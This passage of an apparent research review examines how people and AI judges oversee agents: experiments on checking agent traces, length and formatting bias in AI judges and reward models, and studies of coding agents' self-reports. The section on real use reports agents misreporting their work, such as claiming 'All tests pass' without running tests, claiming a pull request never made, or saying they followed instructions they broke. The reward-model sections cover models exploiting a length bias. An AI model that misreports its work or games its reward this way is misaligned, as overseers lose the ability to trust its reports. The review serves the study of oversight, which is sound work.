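| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence in right answers they accepted (1–7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Confidence in wrong answers they accepted (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

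The researchers report each difference as Hedges' g, which is the difference measured in standard deviations and adjusted for small samples. Accuracy was slightly higher with the new interface (g = 0.18, 95% interval −0.52 to 0.94). The gain came entirely from judging right answers, since people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. They caught wrong answers faster with the new interface (g = −0.65), but the interval for this difference also includes zero.

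With the new interface, people's confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose by 0.85 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.01 to 1.88. People using the ordinary trace felt 1.4 points less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones, while those using the new interface were about equally sure of both. Losing that difference may matter more than the rise itself, because an organisation could have used it to decide which answers to check again. But each average is based on only 11 accepted wrong answers, so a larger study might not find the same pattern.

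The researchers suspect that the highly visible green ticks beside the requirements contributed to the false confidence. They added the ticks based on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still received one. A tick can therefore be as misleading as the written claim "all five requirements verified".

The new interface in the third study kept the entire trace and added a summary, a checklist, assumptions and highlighting, so the study did not test the effect of showing people less. Participants could also use the web, and many did the task themselves, which may have narrowed the difference in accuracy. Several said they would not put in that much effort in everyday life.

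### When checking increases trust

*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) suggests that trusting an agent and checking its work are not always opposed. It introduces PISTA, an agent that pauses after each important change to a spreadsheet, shows the formula and the reason for it, and lets the user question or edit the step before it continues. Sixteen people used PISTA for one task and, for another, an ordinary agent that made all its changes at once and then summarised them.

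Several participants trusted PISTA more because they could check each step. One said that they trusted it more even though they were checking it by hand. The researchers conclude from interviews that people who checked more carefully trusted the output more, but they did not measure whether the two were correlated. But another participant said that trusting PISTA made them feel less need to be thorough.

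Participants met 53% of the task's requirements with PISTA and 50% with the ordinary agent, so the extra trust did not reflect a clearly better spreadsheet. With PISTA, they mentioned more steps, formulas and reasons when explaining what the agent had done, which suggests they understood the work better. They also identified slightly more problems, 2.1 per session compared with 1.8, although this count includes problems that PISTA pointed out.

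More trust after a check can still be entirely justified. Suppose one step in five contains an error, and a careful check would reveal 70% of errors without raising false alarms. If the check finds nothing, the chance that the step is wrong falls to

(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8) = 0.07

If a step has a 20% chance of being wrong, a superficial check that would reveal only 10% of errors lowers that chance to about 18% when it finds nothing. The person checking should hardly trust the step more than before, but may feel as reassured as after a thorough check. Many of the programmers who missed silent defects had made superficial checks. Whether PISTA's users were right to trust it more therefore depends on how many errors their checks could have revealed, which the researchers did not measure.

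People also need the right evidence to check an agent's work, and an agent can produce a lot of material without supplying it. Hugie and colleagues observed ten biologists who used an agent, Claude Science, to analyse their own images of tissue. The agent produced 75 visualisations across the ten sessions, none of them interactive. The biologists often needed to zoom in on cells to see whether the agent had drawn the cell boundaries correctly. Four left the agent and opened the images in a separate viewer. One needed 24 minutes from the first failed attempt to get a usable view. Eight of the ten also had trouble following what the agent was doing as it worked. The study did not count errors, so it can't show how many the biologists missed.

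### An experiment that varies only volume

None of these experiments varied the amount of agent activity while keeping its quality the same. Skitka and Parasuraman varied whether people had an aid, how reliable it was or what else they had to do. Dissanayake and colleagues varied whether the code was flawed and whether the flaw was visible. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues and Sabouri and colleagues varied how people saw and controlled the agent's work. The argument that more activity weakens people's checking therefore combines findings about divided attention with complaints about long traces, which none of these studies tested together.

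In *ReTrace*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) came closer to keeping the content the same across formats. They showed 18 people reasoning traces from an AI model, either as raw text or in one of two interactive diagrams that people could expand to read the original words. People described the model's strategy more accurately with the diagrams and found the work less demanding. However, the diagrams added summaries written by a second model, and the researchers measured how well people understood the reasoning, not whether they could catch an error in it.

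A better test could use supplier searches like the purchasing manager's. Researchers would prepare a set of reports about different products, half of them sound and half with a misread requirement, and make three versions of each:

| Version | What the overseer can read | Tool calls shown at the top |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 5 pages | 40 |
| Short with a high count | The same 5 pages | 400 |
| Long | The same 5 pages, spread among 25 others | 400 |

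The 25 extra pages would contain accurate profiles of firms the agent had rejected, so they would add nothing to the case for the three it recommended. The agent would repeat searches to make the higher count true. The one sentence that reveals the misreading would be worded the same way in every flawed report.

The first two versions differ only in a number, so comparing them would show whether activity impresses people. Comparing the second and third would show the effect of the extra reading. Half the participants would also answer messages while they worked, because the flight experiments suggest that the long version would do the most harm when attention is divided.

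Participants would accept or reject each report, name any error they found and estimate the chance that the report was sound. The researchers could then calculate d' and c for each version. If the high count made people more lenient, c would rise and d' would stay about the same. If the extra pages made people check less carefully without making them more trusting, d' would fall in the long version but the average estimate of soundness would not change. The bulk might also make people suspicious, and they would then reject more of both sound and flawed reports.

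The experiment would have to be much larger than the existing ones. If people reject 60% of the flawed reports in the short version, it would need roughly 385 judgements of flawed reports for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 50% in the long version. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 24 judgements of wrong answers for each interface. If every participant judged two flawed and two sound reports in each version, at five minutes a report, the experiment would need about 190 people for an hour each. A five-minute limit would make the long version harder to check, so another group would need to work without a limit.

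## How AI judges respond to length and detail

The purchasing manager could ask a second AI model to check the supplier report. Companies increasingly use models this way, because people can't keep up with what agents produce and a model costs far less than a person. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, put the cost of comparing two answers at about $0.05 with GPT-4 and $0.75 with a person. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, paid about $0.001 with a cheaper recent model. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, cite hundreds of documented cases of companies relying on AI judges.

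A judge is usually an ordinary language model. The developer tells it to be impartial, gives it a question and two answers, and asks it to explain its reasoning briefly and then choose the first answer, the second or a tie. Some models favour whichever answer comes first, so developers often ask twice with the order reversed and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. Other judges read a single piece of work and accept it, reject it or score it. A judge of an agent's work may also receive the trace or the log.

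### From one clear bias to mixed results

Saito and colleagues first had GPT-4 compare answers to creative-writing requests, such as a blog post about a trip to Hawaii. GPT-4 tended to choose the longer answer, and almost always did when the difference in length was large. The longer answers may have been better, so the researchers then turned to conversations in which people had already chosen the more helpful of two assistants.

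They based their measure of verbosity bias on accuracy parity. A judge satisfies accuracy parity if it agrees with people equally often when they chose the longer answer and when they chose the shorter one. The bias is the departure from parity:

verbosity bias = P(judge disagrees, when people chose the shorter answer) − P(judge disagrees, when people chose the longer answer)

A positive value means that the judge favors length more than people do. Saito and colleagues obtained 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5. For example, if GPT-4 had disagreed with people in 20 of every 100 cases where they chose the longer answer, it would have disagreed in about 53 of every 100 where they chose the shorter one.

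The measure treats people's choices as correct, so a judge that shared people's weakness for padding would score zero, while a perfect judge could score well above zero. Suppose the longer answer is better in 70% of pairs, and people pick the better answer 80% of the time regardless of length. They would be wrong 37% of the time when they chose the shorter answer and 10% of the time when they chose the longer one. A judge that always picked the better answer would have a "verbosity bias" of 0.27, the difference between those rates. GPT-4's score of 0.328 may therefore overstate how much it favoured length for its own sake.

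Soumik avoided this problem by writing pairs for which the right verdict was known. In 50 pairs, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but with no new facts, so a fair judge should call these ties. The second column of the table gives the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter. The third gives the correlation between length and verdict that Norman and colleagues measured for the same models on MT-Bench, a standard set of 2,391 comparisons between ordinary answers.

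| Judge | Net preference for the expanded answer | Correlation of length with verdict, ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

Three of Soumik's five judges favoured padding, one was neutral and one leaned slightly against it, although a net difference of six pairs out of 50 could be chance. In another 25 pairs, the shorter answer was the longer one cut to about 40% of its length, and all five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. This suggests that Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o did not mark answers down simply for being long.

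Formatting affected most of these judges more than length did. Four of the five strongly preferred answers with headings and bullet points to plain prose with the same content, by a net 0.40 to 0.76. Two people who judged 30 of these pairs chose the formatted version only 57% of the time. Agents' reports tend to be both long and heavily formatted, so a judge's reaction to a real report's formatting could easily be mistaken for a reaction to its length.

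Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and none had a correlation above 0.011. They recommend no longer giving verbosity bias a prominent place when validating judges, but warn that they used only one set of instructions. Their recommendation seems premature, since three of the same models clearly favoured padding in Soumik's test. A correlation near zero on ordinary answers is also hard to interpret. If longer answers are better on average, a fair judge should choose them more often, which would make the correlation positive. Zero could mean that length didn't matter in these comparisons, or that a dislike of length cancelled out a preference for complete answers.

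### Taking length out of the score

Developers who use AI judges to rank models can try to remove the effect of length afterwards. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) does this for a leaderboard where a GPT-4 Turbo judge compares each model's answers to 805 requests with a fixed baseline model's. A model's win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers its answer.

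They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's preferences. For each request,

log-odds that the model wins = model term + φ × tanh(d / s) + request term

The model term reflects how good the model is compared with the baseline, and the request term allows for some requests being harder for the baseline than others. The difference in length between the two answers is d, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The function tanh flattens out as the difference grows, reaching 0.76 at one standard deviation and 0.96 at two. The regression estimates φ, the strength of the length effect, separately for each model.

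Dubois and colleagues then set the regression's length term to zero, leave the other terms unchanged, and recalculate the win rate. For example, when they asked GPT-4 Turbo, which was also the baseline, to answer in as much detail as possible, it beat its own ordinary answers 64.3% of the time. The adjusted win rate was 51.6%. If all requests are treated alike, these rates are log-odds of 0.588 and 0.064, so the length term in effect accounted for the difference of 0.524. If the detailed answers were one standard deviation longer, the length coefficient φ would be 0.524 / 0.76, or about 0.69.

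| Model | Asked to be concise | No instruction | Asked for detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, raw | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1, raw | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| Claude 2.1, adjusted | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, raw | 13.7% | 18.3% | 24.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, adjusted | 23.0% | 23.7% | 23.2% |

After the adjustment, Mixtral scored almost the same whatever its instructions, but Claude 2.1 still scored 12 points higher when told to be detailed instead of concise. The remaining gain could reflect useful content or a length effect that the regression missed. The adjustment also raised the rank correlation with people's votes on Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, which suggests that the AI judge had favoured length more than the voters did.

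Dubois and colleagues' adjustment for length, like Chatbot Arena's, can take away credit that a model deserves. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* divides the win rate into desirability and "information mass". Desirability covers qualities such as correctness and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in an answer, which does depend on length. A regression on word counts can't separate that information from padding of the same length. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the user wants to compare the models as if their answers were equally long.

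The estimate is also unreliable for a model whose answers are always about the same length relative to the baseline's. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the regression needs both long and short answers from each model to estimate how length affects its win rate, and that the leaderboard does not check for this. If a model's answers are always twice as long as the baseline's, the data can't show whether it wins because its answers are better or because they are longer. The paper suggests asking such models for some shorter and some longer answers.

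### Training on scores that favour length

A judge's preferences matter more when developers use them for training. A reward model is a judge that gives an answer a single number. Developers train it on pairs of answers for which people, or another AI model, have chosen the better one. They then adjust a language model so that it produces high-scoring answers more often. The usual way to train a reward model assumes that

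P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time, the reward model has to score the longer answer 0.20 higher to match their choices. The language model can then raise its score on any question by writing more.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the benefit of reinforcement learning from human feedback came from longer answers. They trained language models on three kinds of data and compared the scores of answers of similar length before and after training.

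| Training data | Average length before | Average length after | Share of the score gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web questions, people's choices | 100 tokens | 230 tokens | 2% |
| Technical questions, upvotes | 203 tokens | 257 tokens | 53% |
| Conversations, artificial choices | 59 tokens | 94 tokens | 27% |

For the web questions, nearly all of the improvement in score came from longer answers. The researchers also replaced the reward model with a simple formula that rewarded answers for approaching a target length. AI judges preferred the resulting model's answers to the original model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the normally trained model. The judges' preference for length can't fully explain this, because the model trained on length alone averaged only 118 tokens per answer, while the longest of eight answers from the original model averaged 141 tokens and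 won just 48% of the time. Training for length seems to have made the answers more descriptive as well as longer.

The reward model for the web questions had learned little apart from length. When Singhal and colleagues balanced its training data so that longer and shorter answers were chosen equally often, its accuracy at predicting people's choices fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

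Models still become wordier in training. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model trained against a reward model can exploit the reward model's bias toward long answers, writing more without a matching gain in quality. It also explains that even without such a bias, when a program checks whether the final answer is right, a model may learn to reason at great length because this slightly improves its chances of getting the answer right.

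Their remedy is to multiply the reward by a factor that shrinks as the answer gets longer than others to the same question:

adjusted reward = reward / (1 + α × length / average length)

With α at 0.5, an answer of average length would keep 67% of its reward, and one twice as long would keep 50%. Because the reward is multiplied, an answer with a reward of zero gains nothing from being short. If developers instead subtract a length penalty, a model can raise its score with short, useless answers. When a program checked the answers in training, a model with the multiplied reward scored 88.7 on a mathematics test, using 2,405 tokens per answer, compared with 87.2 and 5,788 tokens for standard training.

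Some newer reward models are biased against long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer and a right one, and varied the length of the right answer. An older model, DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the right answer was concise, but usually chose it when it was verbose. Several newer models penalised the verbose version. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think they overcorrected. Training against such a model could favour a short wrong answer over a long right one.

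A penalty for length can also make a model overconfident. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a length penalty. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but also overconfident, and it answered fewer open trivia questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. The same training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused the shift. In the supplier search, an agent trained with such a penalty might write a shorter report and claim even more firmly to have verified all five requirements.

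Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases of this kind, and none reported enough evidence to show that a bias had been removed without another replacing it. Better results on a fixed test are not enough to show this. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, for example, reports that a length correction raised the scores of 33 reward models on a standard benchmark by an average of 3.11 points. This shows that the corrected models were better at choosing between existing answers, but not what a language model would learn to write if developers trained it on their scores.

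### Judging an agent's steps

Most of this evidence concerns answers to single questions, but an AI overseer of an agent has to judge a whole run, including its tool calls and their results. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) proposes a direct test of whether judges favour longer runs. The test takes a correct run and makes a copy with redundant steps added at the end. A judge sees the two runs in both orders and chooses the better one each time. Its trajectory-length bias is the share of times it chooses the longer copy. Because the added steps are redundant, the test comes very close to varying volume alone.

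KC has reported results from this test only for written answers padded with repeated sentences, not for agents' runs. A small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, preferred the padded answer in 7.5% of English comparisons, 17.5% of those in Arabic and Swahili, and 25% of those in Hindi. Each percentage comes from 40 judgements of ten texts, so the differences between languages are uncertain. The judge usually treated repetition as a flaw, but larger judges may not do the same with 400 tool calls.

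In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) tested judges on agents' runs but did not vary the runs' length. The runs came from a simulated customer-support desk, where a script checked each customer's order and eligibility before issuing a refund or passing the case on. Mohammadi copied correct runs and inserted one fault into each copy, such as a refund without the eligibility check, so each faulty run differed from its original only in the fault and its consequences. The judges reviewed 300 faulty runs and 100 clean ones.

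| Judge | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Paired difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-sized model, reads only the request and reply | 61% | 33% | +0.16 |
| Same model, told to check every step | 86% | 0% | +0.83 |
| Smaller model, told to check every step | 99% | 100% | −0.01 |

The paired difference is the share of faulty runs flagged minus the share of their originals flagged. It differs from the gap between the first two columns because some originals had several faulty copies and others had not been judged. The smaller model flagged everything, so it would look excellent in a test that used only faulty runs. In signal detection terms, it had almost no sensitivity and a very strict criterion for passing a run.

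Four of the six kinds of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. The judge that read only the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these cases, depending on the kind, but it flagged the clean originals, whose replies were identical, just as often. The supplier search has the same problem, since the agent's self-report could read the same whether it had looked up factories or registered offices.

The medium-sized model detected faults much better when it could see the steps, and better still when it was told to check each one. With that instruction, it flagged every fault that left the reply unchanged and none of the clean runs, a paired difference of 1.00. When it saw the same steps but was asked only about the reply, the difference on these faults was 0.69. However, the judge that checked every step often missed faults in the reply itself. Mohammadi had added one of four invented promises to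 some replies. The judge flagged one of the promises every time, but the other three only once in 42 cases. The clean runs had only six steps each, so they can't show how well a judge would check a log with 400 entries.

### Four levels of trace

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng et al., 2026) tested whether a more detailed trace makes an AI overseer easier to satisfy. Five models reviewed an assistant's restaurant recommendations in 19 tasks. In one task, the user wanted a French restaurant in Nashville that was affordable and had good food and service. The overseer saw four candidates, seven excerpts from customer reviews and the recommendation. In the sound version, the assistant recommended a restaurant that met all three requirements. In the flawed version, it recommended one that was too expensive, and in one of the excerpts a customer complained about an $80 meal for two.

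The researchers kept the recommendation and the reviews the same and changed the trace. It had four levels:

- no trace
- a four-step summary
- a longer walkthrough that claimed to have checked each requirement in turn
- the same walkthrough with an extra claim to have re-examined one particular requirement, which in the flawed version was the one the restaurant failed

They also varied whether each excerpt had a label naming the restaurant it described. Each overseer judged every combination three times, which produced 4,551 usable judgements. These are the combined results without labels:

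| Trace | Flawed work rejected | Sound work rejected | Correct decisions | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 80% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Summary | 99% | 50% | 75% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Walkthrough | 100% | 60% | 70% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Walkthrough with extra claim | 100% | 60% | 70% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

The overseers caught almost every flawed recommendation at every level, and in 98% of those cases they named the requirement that the restaurant failed. But they rejected more of the sound recommendations as the trace grew. Their sensitivity changed little, while their criterion moved towards rejection. People in the quiz experiment by Steyvers and colleagues reacted in the opposite way, becoming more confident in AI answers when the explanations were longer.

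The evidence that d' stayed stable is weaker than the evidence that c shifted. Without labels or a trace, the overseers missed about four of 285 flawed recommendations, and with a walkthrough they missed none. With so few misses, one or two more can change d' noticeably. The tasks were also too easy for a trace to improve detection much, even if it would have helped with harder ones.

The extra caution is easier to justify when more of the work is flawed. Chen and colleagues calculate that if half of 1,000 recommendations were flawed, adding the walkthrough would prevent seven missed errors but cause 105 more false rejections. It would be worthwhile only if a missed error were at least 15 times as bad as a false rejection. If only one recommendation in ten were flawed, a missed error would have to be about 135 times as bad.

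### Labels and differences between overseers

The two Claude models changed much less than the other three.

| Overseer | Sound work rejected: no trace, no labels | Most detailed trace, no labels | Most detailed trace, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 58% | 96% | 65% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26% | 37% | Little effect of trace |
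| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22% | 30% | Little effect of trace |

The three models that reacted strongly all have openly available weights, but they also differ from the Claude models in size, developer and training. Five models are too few to establish which of these differences matters. Qwen3-Next's stated confidence was almost the same whether it was wrong or right, averaging 94.4 out of 100 when it rejected sound work and 94.9 when it accepted it. Gemma's averaged 75.6 and 91.3, so a company could at least have had a person check Gemma's less confident rejections.

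Every overseer rejected sound work less often when the excerpts were labelled. Without labels, about 60% of the reasons overseers gave for rejecting it were that they could not tell which restaurant a review described. With labels, no overseer gave that reason. It is debatable whether these rejections were mistakes, because the researchers had told the overseers to verify claims against the evidence, and nobody could have done so with unlabelled reviews. A careful person might also have refused to approve the recommendation.

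That defence doesn't explain why longer traces led to more rejections when the evidence stayed the same, or why this still happened with labels. With labels, Gemma rejected 5% of sound work when it saw no trace and 30% when it saw the most detailed one, while MiniMax's rate rose from 26% to 54% and Qwen3-Next's from 25% to 65%. About half of the reasons for false rejections with labels were that no review confirmed a requirement. The researchers think that each claim in a trace gives the overseer something more to confirm, and that some overseers treat an unconfirmed claim as false.

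### Length or claims of verification

The more detailed traces were longer and contained more claims to have checked something. Chen and colleagues argue that these claims, rather than length alone, affected the judges' decisions. They note that labels changed the rejection rate by 20 to 32 points in the three affected models while the trace stayed the same length, and that the longest trace did not cause the most rejections. Compared with no trace, the odds of rejecting sound work were 1.40 times as high with the summary, 2.82 times with the walkthrough and 2.71 times with the extra claim.

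Neither argument is conclusive. The effect of labels shows that something besides length matters, but length could matter too. The levelling off is equally strong evidence against both explanations. The longest trace had both the most words and the most explicit claim of verification, so it should have caused more rejections under either one. A better comparison would include a long trace that described the agent's searches but contained no claim of verification.

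The overseers could always see the review that exposed a flawed recommendation, so these results show only that a detailed trace didn't make them ignore visible evidence. They might behave differently if the evidence were missing or buried on page 22. In the supplier search, an AI overseer that received only the report and its sources might find nothing to contradict the claim about production in the EU. A suspicious overseer might correctly reject the report because nothing confirmed the claim. But if it also rejected most sound reports, the manager would have little reason to take its rejections seriously.

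## What agents report in real use and how much of it people check

The AI overseers in Chen and colleagues' experiment had to read whatever trace the researchers supplied and reach a verdict, but a developer using a coding agent can choose to read only its closing message. Records from real projects show how much of the agent's work these messages cover, and other data give some idea of how often people check further.

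### One action in eleven

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared agents' self-reports with their logs in 5,851 sessions, which contained 355,942 tool calls. Developers had recorded the sessions while working on their own public projects, mostly with Claude Code, the coding agent made by Anthropic. The researchers used a language model to split each self-report into separate claims, and they matched each claim to at most one action in the log. Omission is the share of actions that no claim refers to:

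omission = 1 − (actions that a claim refers to) / (all actions in the log)

Recoverability measures how much of the log someone could reconstruct from the self-report alone. A language model reads the report and lists the actions it implies by type, such as reading a file, editing one or fetching something from the web. The score, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, is

recoverability = 2 × (listed actions that match the log) / (actions listed + actions in the log)

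Suppose a small version of the supplier search took ten actions: six lookups in company registers, two readings of saved files and two edits to the report.

| Self-report | Actions referred to | Omission | Actions a reader could list | Recoverability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I looked up Firm A in the register and wrote the recommendations." | 2 of 10 | 80% | 1 lookup, 1 edit | 0.33 |
| "I made six register lookups and wrote the recommendations." | 2 of 10 | 80% | 6 lookups, 1 edit | 0.82 |

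Both reports score the same on omission because each contains two claims. The second scores much better on reconstructing the log, but only because it includes a number. Neither report shows that the agent looked up offices when it should have looked up factories, and a report could score better on either measure and still leave that out.

In the real sessions, omission averaged 90.6%, so a self-report referred to about one action in eleven. Recoverability averaged 0.20. The typical session had 59 actions and the typical report contained four claims, which can refer to at most 7% of those actions, so the omission figure mostly reflects how short the reports were.

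A developer can't use a thin report as a warning, because reports were about equally thin whether or not the work needed correction. According to the paper's abstract, omission did not depend on this, but in the detailed analysis the omission rate was 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. That difference is too small to notice in practice.

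A high omission score doesn't mean an agent is dishonest, since any summary has to leave things out, and one that mentioned all 59 actions would be as long as the log. Which actions an agent leaves out matters much more than how many. If the agent in the supplier search had added "I took production in the EU to mean a registered office there", its omission score would hardly have changed, but the manager would have had the information she needed.

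### Reports that resemble the plan

Agents often announce a plan before they start, and then depart from it. In the sessions where Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could identify a plan, agents never carried out about 28% of the planned steps. The researchers wanted to know whether the self-report then described the plan or the work. They turned the plan, the log and the report into sequences of action types and calculated

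drift = (share of the report that fits the plan, in order) − (share of the report that fits the log, in order)

For example, suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads and edits the file but never runs the tests, yet reports that it edited the file and ran the tests. Both claims match the plan, but only one matches the log, so the drift is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

Across 2,327 sessions, the median drift was zero, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the work. But drift rose as agents departed further from their plans (rank correlation 0.55). Reports were closer to the log of the work when agents had followed their plan exactly, and closer to the plan when agents had abandoned most of it.

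Part of this pattern follows from the definitions. If the log contains every planned step in the planned order, anything in the report that fits the plan must also fit the log, and drift can't be above zero. The more planned steps are missing from the log, the higher the drift can go, so some correlation would probably appear even with the reports shuffled among the sessions. The researchers adjusted for the lengths of the plan, log and report, and the result was almost unchanged, but this adjustment doesn't solve the problem. Comparing the real reports with shuffled ones would show how much of the drift is real.

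### Counting false claims

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to count the claims that the log did not support. They used simple rules to check some claims, such as those that named a file, and a language model to classify most of the rest. By this count, 35.3% of claims had no support. They then checked 99 of the model's verdicts by hand. The model had marked 66 of these claims as supported, but the researchers found support for only 36. Their verdicts matched the model's in 56% of cases, only slightly better than chance.

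In 37 cases the model credited the agent with something that a person could not find in the log, and it made the opposite mistake in only seven. The researchers therefore draw no conclusion from the 35.3%, although they expect the true share to be higher. They can't get a better estimate from the hand check, because they chose its 99 claims to cover each kind of verdict, not to represent all claims. The model mostly erred toward leniency, whereas the overseers in the restaurant experiment became harder to satisfy as the trace grew.

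One agent reported "All tests pass" after a series of commands that searched the test files but never ran them. Another reported that it had created a pull request, but according to its log, it had only inspected an automated check and read some files. Both messages were short, and a developer could have taken either as confirmation that the task was finished.

Tang and colleagues examined 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or pushed back. In 22.6% of them, the agent had misreported its own progress, for instance by claiming that an upload or a deployment had succeeded when the developer's next message showed that it hadn't. That is about 18 misreports for every 100 sessions. In more than a quarter of the misreports, the agent had also broken an explicit instruction while reporting that it had followed it.

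*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) cites a much lower figure, from an analysis by the research group Transluce that found agents overselling their success in 1.8% of sessions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used the SWE-chat collection of sessions, which also supplied over a quarter of Tang and colleagues' sessions. The studies behind the two figures must have counted different things, and a company that wanted to know how often its own agents misreport would have to choose a definition before using either number.

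Misreports made up a growing share of Tang and colleagues' episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, but episodes of all kinds became rarer, so agents did not necessarily misreport more often. Some of the growth may come from developers moving from agents built into code editors to command-line agents, where misreports make up a larger share of episodes (26.7% compared with 20.4%). The share also rose within each group, but not by enough to rule out chance.

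These figures would not include an agent's claim that "All tests pass" if nobody questioned it. Of the 1,504 episodes of all kinds that were visibly resolved in the conversation, the agent corrected itself unprompted in 3% and only after the developer pushed back in 91%.

### What users approve and what they keep

Coding agents can also ask for permission before they act, though figures on how people respond are rarely published. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests to carry out a single action, such as running a command, but rejected 39% of whole plans.

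A 97% approval rate is compatible with careful checking, because a perfect overseer would approve 99% of requests if one in a hundred deserved refusal. Users' settings are better evidence of how much they check. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point switched off approval requests or told the agent not to ask again about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with requests switched off. Anthropic also found that paid testers caught fewer planted dangerous commands the more requests they had already seen. The company published these figures to justify replacing most requests with its own automated check, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly.

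The contrast between requests and plans may be an effect of volume, since a user may see dozens of requests in a session and only a few plans. It may also reflect their content, since a plan contains choices that a user may dislike, while most commands are routine. Anthropic's records can't separate these explanations, because nobody showed users the same decision sometimes as one plan and sometimes as 50 requests.

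Developers also decide how much of an agent's code to keep, and in Baumann and colleagues' data on almost 18,000 sessions, 59% of the code that agents wrote ended up in a commit. Sessions they class as "vibe coding", in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, grew from under 20% of sessions in February 2026 to over 50% in the most recent months.

| Who wrote the committed code | Agent's code that developers kept | New security weaknesses per 1,000 lines |
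|---|---|---|
| Developer only | – | 0.12 |
| Developer and agent | 56% | 0.15 |
| Agent, almost entirely | 65% | 0.47 |

Developers kept the most code when the agent wrote nearly all of it. Baumann and colleagues note that the developers may have either found the agent's work more suitable or checked it less closely. The security weaknesses counted by an automated scanner make the second explanation more plausible. A small laboratory study provides similar evidence. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) found that professionals who delegated more of a data-analysis task completed more of it but were more likely to produce an invalid solution.

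However, developers may also hand over different kinds of projects, such as quick prototypes, where they care less about security. When the agent wrote all the code, they still objected to its work or asked for corrections after roughly 46% of prompts, about as often as in other sessions. They may have been reacting to what they saw in the running program without reading the code, which would explain how the code could have more security weaknesses despite their frequent objections.

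### Reviewing agents' code

On shared projects, someone other than the author usually reviews a pull request before it is accepted. Agents have made these requests easier to produce. Anthropic reports that, among business customers, users who let Claude Code work without asking permission produce about 25% more pull requests, although these may be keen users who were already more productive.

Projects now review a larger share of agents' work than they used to. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) examined projects on the code-hosting site GitHub and found that more than half of agents' pull requests merged in spring 2025 had received no review. By February 2026 that share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the rate for people's pull requests, which stayed at around 14%. If the growing number of agent-written changes had simply overwhelmed reviewers, the share without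 a review should have risen.

A review can still be superficial. In every month, projects merged agents' pull requests faster than people's, which might reflect hasty reading or simpler changes. Among projects that merged some work unreviewed, 69% of agents' changes to tests went in without a review, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. The researchers take this to mean that projects save their attention for riskier changes. That would be sensible, but it carries a risk, because faulty code can later pass a faulty test.

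The share of agents' work that projects accept varies widely with whose work and which projects researchers count. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) cites a study of 567 pull requests that people made with Claude Code. Projects merged 84% of them, and just over half of those went in without further changes. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) covers 11,048 agent pull requests from popular projects, which accepted 61% of them. No person had commented on 1,249 of these. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looks at changes meant to make software faster. In five projects it studied, maintainers merged 41% of agents' pull requests and 80% of people's.

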